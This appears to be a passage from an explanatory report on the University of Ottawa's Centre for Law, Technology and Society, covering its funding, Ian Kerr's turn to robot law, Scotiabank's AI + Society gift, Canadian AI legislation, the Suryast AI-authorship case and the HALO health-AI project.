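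The federal privacy commissioner remains a funder too. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records $48,702.50 for a CIPPIC study that runs from May 2026 to March 2027. The study examines the software that some video games install deep in a player's computer to catch cheats. Players who refuse it cannot play, which raises doubts about whether they have really consented. Before adjusting for inflation, the sum is slightly less than the commissioner's office gave in 2007.

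### The Startup Law Clinic

The Centre also lists a second clinic, the uOttawa Startup Law Clinic, among its initiatives. According to the University of Ottawa, it gives legal help to early-stage companies, especially those that hope to bring about social change. Students learn about the legal problems new businesses face, and the clinic aims to help Ottawa's startup community grow. It helps founders with their own companies' affairs, whereas CIPPIC looks for cases with wider consequences.

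### Research money and donations

Most of the large research projects on the Centre's website have their own funders. The University of Ottawa describes the eQuality Project as a seven-year partnership funded by SSHRC. Valerie Steeves and Jane Bailey led the project and worked with teachers, community groups, policymakers and young people to find out what promotes privacy, equality and healthy relationships online.

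Open AIR, the network on African innovation to which several associate members belong, has three funders: SSHRC, Universities Canada and the International Development Research Centre, a federal body that supports research in developing countries. Its researchers work in Canada and more than 20 African countries, and study how to balance control over knowledge with access to it. A patent or copyright can reward an inventor or author but also put the result out of other people's reach. Because the researchers are so widely spread, a good part of the budget presumably goes to work outside Ottawa.

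Grants like these and the privacy commissioner's payments to CIPPIC pay for specific research. Like the research chairs, they may bring the Centre events, student jobs and some reputation, but its director could not use Open AIR money to cover a shortfall elsewhere. Large gifts can also come with conditions, as Scotiabank's gift for AI research did.

Ordinary donations are the Centre's least restricted funding. Donors can write a cheque to "University of Ottawa - CLTS", and the university deducts 4.76 per cent for administration. The University of Ottawa's *Support the Centre for Law, Technology and Society* says that the money will strengthen "every single area" of the Centre, which gives the director wide discretion over how to spend it. Donors who want a more specific purpose can give to memorial funds named after Ian Kerr and Chigbo Ikejiani.

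The appeal gives no total for any of these funds and no annual budget for the Centre. With more donations, according to the appeal, the Centre could offer a new scholarship, improve its workspaces, send students to conferences abroad and invite more well-known speakers. It could also "envision a visiting professorship", which suggests that the Centre could not afford one when it wrote the appeal.

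## From internet and privacy law to AI governance

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It was not on the programme when the Centre opened in 2010, but by 2026 it was the subject of research chairs held by two members, a court case and many of the Centre's events. Ian Kerr, who came to AI through privacy, started the change.

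### Kerr's route from privacy to robots

Kerr explained the connection in an interview, the McGill Reporter's *Can robots invade your privacy?* (2018). He argued that privacy law assumes only a conscious being can invade someone's privacy. Governments could therefore defend mass surveillance on the grounds that only software had read people's emails. Kerr thought this defence ignored the real harm. Software can form beliefs about people, sort them into categories and help decide what happens to them, often without their knowledge, and a robot can then act on the decision with nobody watching.

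Ian Kerr had been teaching and writing about robots for some time. He taught courses including "Building Better Humans" and edited the book *Robot Law* with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin, law professors in the United States, according to iankerr.ca's *Press Kit*. He also received a $187,990 SSHRC grant for a project on governing machines with AI, which he led with Jacquelyn Burkell of Western University and Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the University of Ottawa's *Ian Kerr has been awarded a SSHRC Insight Grant*.

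In late 2017 Kerr renewed his Canada Research Chair. It kept the title "Ethics, Law and Technology", but the research would now be about robots, AI and the merging of humans with machines. The University of Ottawa put the chair's value at $1.5 million, slightly more than a Tier 1 chair now pays over a full term, so the figure may include other money. The university also credited Kerr with pioneering a new discipline, which is a little generous because he shared much of the early work with Americans.

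That November, he and other researchers wrote to the federal government asking for a ban on AI weapons, the student newspaper The Fulcrum reported. He died in August 2019, less than two years into the new term, and his colleagues did most of the later work.

### We Robot 2020

We Robot is a conference on robots, law and policy that began at the University of Miami in 2012. The University of Ottawa calls Kerr one of the conference's founders, although the university's 2020 programme lists Froomkin and Calo as "co-creators".

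The Centre planned to host We Robot for about 200 people on 2-4 April 2020, and to celebrate its tenth anniversary and Kerr's legacy the day before. The pandemic moved the conference online and delayed it to 22-25 September, according to the University of Ottawa's *WeRobot Heads North!*. Grossman (2020) noted that it was the first We Robot hosted outside the United States. The organisers kept the usual format, in which a discussant presents and criticises a paper and the author then responds, but recorded the sessions in advance.

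Jason Millar, one of the three co-chairs, presented work with Elizabeth Gray on fairness when algorithms control how people move around. Jeremy de Beer and four co-authors wrote about getting African priorities into AI policy, according to the University of Ottawa's *We Robot 2020*. Another paper examined Canada's directive on automated decisions. The Centre's members had raised much the same concerns about earlier technologies.

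Microsoft was the main sponsor and Intel also contributed, so technology companies were helping to pay for a discussion of how to regulate their products. The Centre's new AI programme had a similar arrangement with a bank.

### Scotiabank's $750,000

The university and Scotiabank, one of Canada's largest banks, announced the AI + Society Initiative on 28 January 2020. Florian Martin-Bariteau would lead the initiative. The bank would give $750,000 over four years, according to 3BL Media's *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation*. This averages $187,500 a year, slightly less than the funding for one Tier 1 chair.

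The money funded two lines of research. The first, on inclusion, was about how to design AI without worsening existing injustices. Martin-Bariteau liked to illustrate the problem with a viral video of an automatic soap dispenser that responded to a light-skinned person's hand but not to a dark-skinned person's. The second compared how countries regulate AI and automation, so that Canadian policymakers could learn from them.

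The university planned a postdoctoral fellowship for each subject. It also planned to send students and professors to research centres in Israel, Brazil and Mexico, run workshops and invite foreign speakers. The first publicly named fellow was B. Courtney Doagoo, an intellectual property researcher with an Ottawa doctorate. Her job was to study the social, economic and cultural effects of AI, advise Martin-Bariteau on a new research initiative and help Millar build a laboratory, according to Law Times' *B. Courtney Doagoo returns to uOttawa as AI & society fellow*. The gift announcement already lists her as a fellow, so she may have started before the bank's money arrived.

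It is hard to tell what the $750,000 produced because the university does not seem to have published a list of results or a breakdown of the spending. One likely result is *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, a 2021 book edited by Martin-Bariteau and Teresa Scassa and listed among the publications on Queen's University's *Machine MD*. The book fits the regulation research well, but professors also edit books like this without special funding.

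A second funder, the Alex Trebek Forum for Dialogue, joined in the summer of 2020. The forum, a university programme named after the late quiz show host, paid for research on AI in healthcare and food production, according to the University of Ottawa. The health researchers asked, among other things, how the federal government should regulate medical devices that contain AI.

Scotiabank's four years of funding should have ended around the start of 2024, and neither the bank nor the university appears to have announced a renewal. The Initiative still had some money in 2025, when it supported a paper prize in Kerr's memory at that year's We Robot, according to the University of Windsor's *We Robot 2025*. Clare Huntington won the prize for a paper on AI companions and family law.

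### Was there really "no hub in Canada"?

When the gift was announced, Martin-Bariteau said, "While there are hubs across the globe, there is no hub in Canada". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the University of Toronto had set up its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in 2019. Its director at the time, Gillian Hadfield, worked on AI governance and held one of the national AI chairs, according to Law Times' *U of T Law professor Gillian Hadfield named Canadian Institute for Advanced*.

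Another counterexample involved a member of the Centre, Céline Castets-Renard, who helped lead part of a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI. The University of Ottawa mentioned this role when it announced her university chair. Martin-Bariteau may have meant something narrower, such as a national network for both ethics and regulation, and 3BL Media's article does describe the plan as the first network "of its kind" in Canada. But a donor or journalist who heard only the quotation would have got the wrong idea.

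### What a bank's gift means for research on regulation

Scotiabank had an interest in the subject it was funding, because banks use AI and must follow any rules that governments make for it. Its executive Lora Paglia saw "a unique opportunity for the industry to work with regulators" on global policies and standards. The university listed industry among the groups that the regulation research would inform.

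There is no evidence that Scotiabank suppressed or softened findings, which is the usual worry about such gifts. But a donor can also have a subtler influence on which questions researchers ask. The University of Ottawa's *AI + Society Initiative* announcement says that researchers need more access to information and data, partly to make AI less biased. This is a respectable academic position, and looking at more data is often the best way to find bias. The position also suits companies that want to train AI systems. A bank might have been less willing to fund a programme on, for example, banning automated credit decisions.

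The announcement does not say who would choose the fellows, whether the bank could see work before publication, or what would happen if the two sides disagreed. The university may have general rules that cover these points, but it did not mention any, and no public reply from the Centre to this sort of criticism has come to light. The size of the sum offered some protection, since Martin-Bariteau and his colleagues had university salaries and could have managed without the bank's money, but a postdoctoral fellow on a short contract would have had more to lose.

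The gift was also fairly ordinary by Canadian standards. In 2017, Scotiabank had given the University of British Columbia $2 million for research on cybersecurity and financial risk, according to BetaKit's *Scotiabank donates $750,000 to University of Ottawa to launch ethical AI initiative*. Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI while directing her institute in Toronto.

### An engineer-philosopher and a European lawyer

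Two appointments gave AI a more permanent place at the Centre than a four-year gift could. Millar worked as an engineer before turning to philosophy, and he had written a chapter of *Robot Law* with Kerr. His Canada Research Chair is in the Faculty of Engineering, which suits his aim of changing how engineers work. According to the University of Ottawa, he planned to study the ethical problems that robots and AI raise, and to develop practical design methods for engineers and policies to match.

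Millar asks which decisions people can properly hand over to a machine. His best-known example is the driverless car. Someone has to decide in advance how the car should behave when every option carries some risk. The University of Ottawa now also gives automated weapons and "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks on their own, as examples. Millar has since renewed the chair. The Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab, which Doagoo helped to plan, has funding from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, a federal funder of research facilities.

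Castets-Renard came to Ottawa in summer 2019 after 17 years as a law professor in Toulouse. Her five-year University Research Chair began on 1 January 2020, a few weeks before the Scotiabank announcement. Her plans included combining legal and technical ways of detecting discrimination by AI systems, and studying what AI means for poorer countries, which often lack the data to build systems that suit them. The announcement called universally beneficial AI "just a myth". She also held a chair at a French AI institute, so she could follow European regulation from the inside.

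Céline Castets-Renard's work under her later Tier 1 Canada Research Chair, in international and comparative AI law, is closer to lawmaking. She plans to identify social risks, draft and test rules, and advise policymakers, according to the University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard awarded Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Law*.

### The failed AI Act and what came after

Canada's first attempt at a general AI law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of the larger Bill C-27. It would have applied across the economy and imposed duties relating to AI systems before they caused harm. It failed with the rest of the bill in January 2025, as Scassa reminded the House of Commons industry committee in testimony published on openparliament.ca.

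Scassa, Michael Geist and Vivek Krishnamurthy, who had previously run CIPPIC, had all appeared before a committee studying the bill. Krishnamurthy thought it was better than the existing law but warned against settling for "a C+ bill", according to openparliament.ca. Another witness, who wanted Parliament to take the AI Act out of the bill and start again, cited Scassa's research as proof of the Act's "lack of substance and credibility" (openparliament.ca). That is the witness's summary of her research, and she may have put it more gently.

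These professors all testified "as an individual". The Centre does not seem to have taken its own position on the Act, so its influence on AI law has come through its members.

In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (March 2026) proposed an AI Transparency Act to the industry committee. The act would require companies to publish their AI policies, disclose which works they use to train large language models, and report on government and police requests about users or content. He cited the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which had raised questions about when OpenAI bans users or reports them to the police. He said a minister should not need to meet with executives to find out.

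Geist's proposal is much narrower than the failed Act. He pointed out that existing laws already apply to AI, and he cited Scassa on the many overlapping guidelines. Castets-Renard's research plan gives more attention to new legal frameworks. The two approaches are compatible, since a country could begin with disclosure and add other duties later, but they imply different views of how much new law Canada needs.

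The government published a 50-page national AI strategy in June 2026. It did not contain the word "copyright", although the minister had promised to address the subject (Global News, *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*, 2026). In November, de Beer joined a new 12-member federal council on AI and culture, whose subjects include the effects of AI on creative industries (University of Ottawa, *Jeremy de Beer to help Canada navigate the complex impact of AI*).

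### Can an AI program be an author?

CIPPIC has gone to court over a copyright registration that names an AI program as a co-author. Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, gave a program called RAGHAV his photograph of a sunset and a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and chose how strongly it should apply the painting's style. In December 2021 Canada's copyright office registered the resulting picture, *Suryast*, with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors. No official had examined the claim, because the online system issues certificates automatically. The American copyright authorities refused a similar application. The Indian authorities registered the picture but later issued a notice of withdrawal.

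On 8 July 2024, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to cancel the Canadian registration or at least remove the name of the program, RAGHAV. The clinic argues that copyright protects work involving human "skill and judgment", that a program has neither, and that Sahni's choice of inputs was too trivial to count. Sahni replies that he used skill in taking the photograph and that RAGHAV made a distinct contribution. According to CIPPIC, he also notes that the law already recognises non-human "makers" of films. Matt Malone, then the clinic's director, told the University of Ottawa that nobody would have brought the case without CIPPIC and the Samuelson-Glushko money.

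Howard Knopf, a copyright lawyer who represented CIPPIC in its first court case, thinks nobody should have brought this one. In *Fair Dealing Week 2026* (HPK, 2026), he doubts that the clinic is an "interested person" entitled to bring it. He also argues that there is no real dispute, because Sahni accepts CIPPIC's account of the facts and takes no position on its right to sue. In his view, the registration hasn't set a precedent either, since anyone with $63 can get a certificate and a court can easily disregard it.

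CIPPIC answers that no private person has a reason to challenge the registration, so the question will go unanswered unless a public interest group raises it. This is a fair point about gaps in the law, but Knopf is probably right that the court could decide the case on narrow grounds. It could, for example, remove only RAGHAV's name and never decide whether Sahni has any copyright in the picture.

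The law firm Lenczner Slaght, in its *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expected a decision in 2026. In June the court allowed a music publishers' association to intervene, and the association filed its arguments on 15 July. According to Music Publishers Canada (2026), the association agrees that only humans can be authors but wants judges to decide case by case how much AI help is too much. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

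### Health AI and the rest of the 2026 programme

The Centre's largest new AI project in 2026 was HALO, short for Health AI and Law in Ottawa. The Centre developed it with the university's Faculty of Medicine and health law centre, and launched it around the time of the national AI strategy. HALO continues work on medical AI that the Trebek Forum funded in 2020. Kumanan Wilson, a professor of medicine, and Vanessa Gruben, who directs the health law centre, co-chair the project.

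HALO offers hospitals, governments and companies advice on the law and policy of health AI. A likely subject is a federal investment of up to $100 million in a health data network across eight provinces, which requires decisions about who may use the records, for what purposes, and who is responsible when an AI system gives bad advice.

The project also aims to grow Canada's health AI economy and help Canadian companies access health data in ways that comply with privacy law, according to the University of Ottawa. The same experts will therefore advise on the rules and promote an industry that has to follow them. This could make their advice more practical, but it calls for the same care as the Scotiabank gift, and HALO's public description includes little about how it will handle conflicts of interest.

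Scassa is also helping to lead a study of how to regulate medical devices that use AI. The federal health research agency awarded Colleen Flood, an associate member of the Centre, a $355,724 grant for the study, according to Queen's University's *CIHR funds Law Dean for global project on safe health AI regulation*. The researchers want to write model laws that other countries could use too.

AI was prominent in the Centre's events that autumn. On 2 November, Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the Technical University of Munich were due to discuss principles for regulating AI. A French-language event on AI in hospitals followed on 10 November, and the federal privacy commissioner was to talk about AI with Elizabeth Dubois in a live podcast recording on 3 December. The University of Ottawa's *Centre for Law, Technology and Society* page also listed talks between 2 and 10 November on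 social media influencers in elections and on American attempts to solve politics with computers. None of the listed events was about quantum technologies, the other new subject in Martin-Bariteau's research plan.

Students have also turned to AI. Both winners of the Centre's 2026 privacy law awards, worth $2,000 each, wrote about it. Chidera Okonkwo's paper was on insurers' use of AI to assess genetic risk, and Ephraim Barrera's essay was on chatbots and violent thoughts after Tumbler Ridge, according to the University of Ottawa. Two papers are a tiny sample, but they suggest how AI has entered the Centre's work. Genetic discrimination and the reporting of dangerous people were privacy problems long before chatbots, and the students wrote about the new form these problems take with AI.

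The call for papers for the Centre's May 2027 conference invites papers on who gains power when people trust technology. The areas of law it lists include privacy, contracts, competition, consumer protection and national security. It also mentions chatbots and devices that interact with the brain, according to the University of Ottawa's *Canadian Technology Law Conference*.

### Catastrophic risk

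The Centre's members work mainly on harms that AI already causes or soon could: discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe medical devices, unaccountable decisions and disputes over creative work. The Centre does not advertise a programme on catastrophic risk, meaning the danger that AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. The closest work is on weapons, and includes Kerr's letter and Millar's 2015 expert testimony on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

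Kerr knew the argument for worrying about more extreme outcomes. His chapter with Millar in *Robot Law* discusses "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", computer scientist Bill Joy's essay on the unforeseen consequences of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. But in the 2018 interview he called society's obsession with super-intelligent machines "the problem", because it distracted people from the risks "right here, right now". He said this four years before ChatGPT was released, and his colleagues may not agree with him. Still, the Centre's AI projects in 2026 largely follow his priorities.
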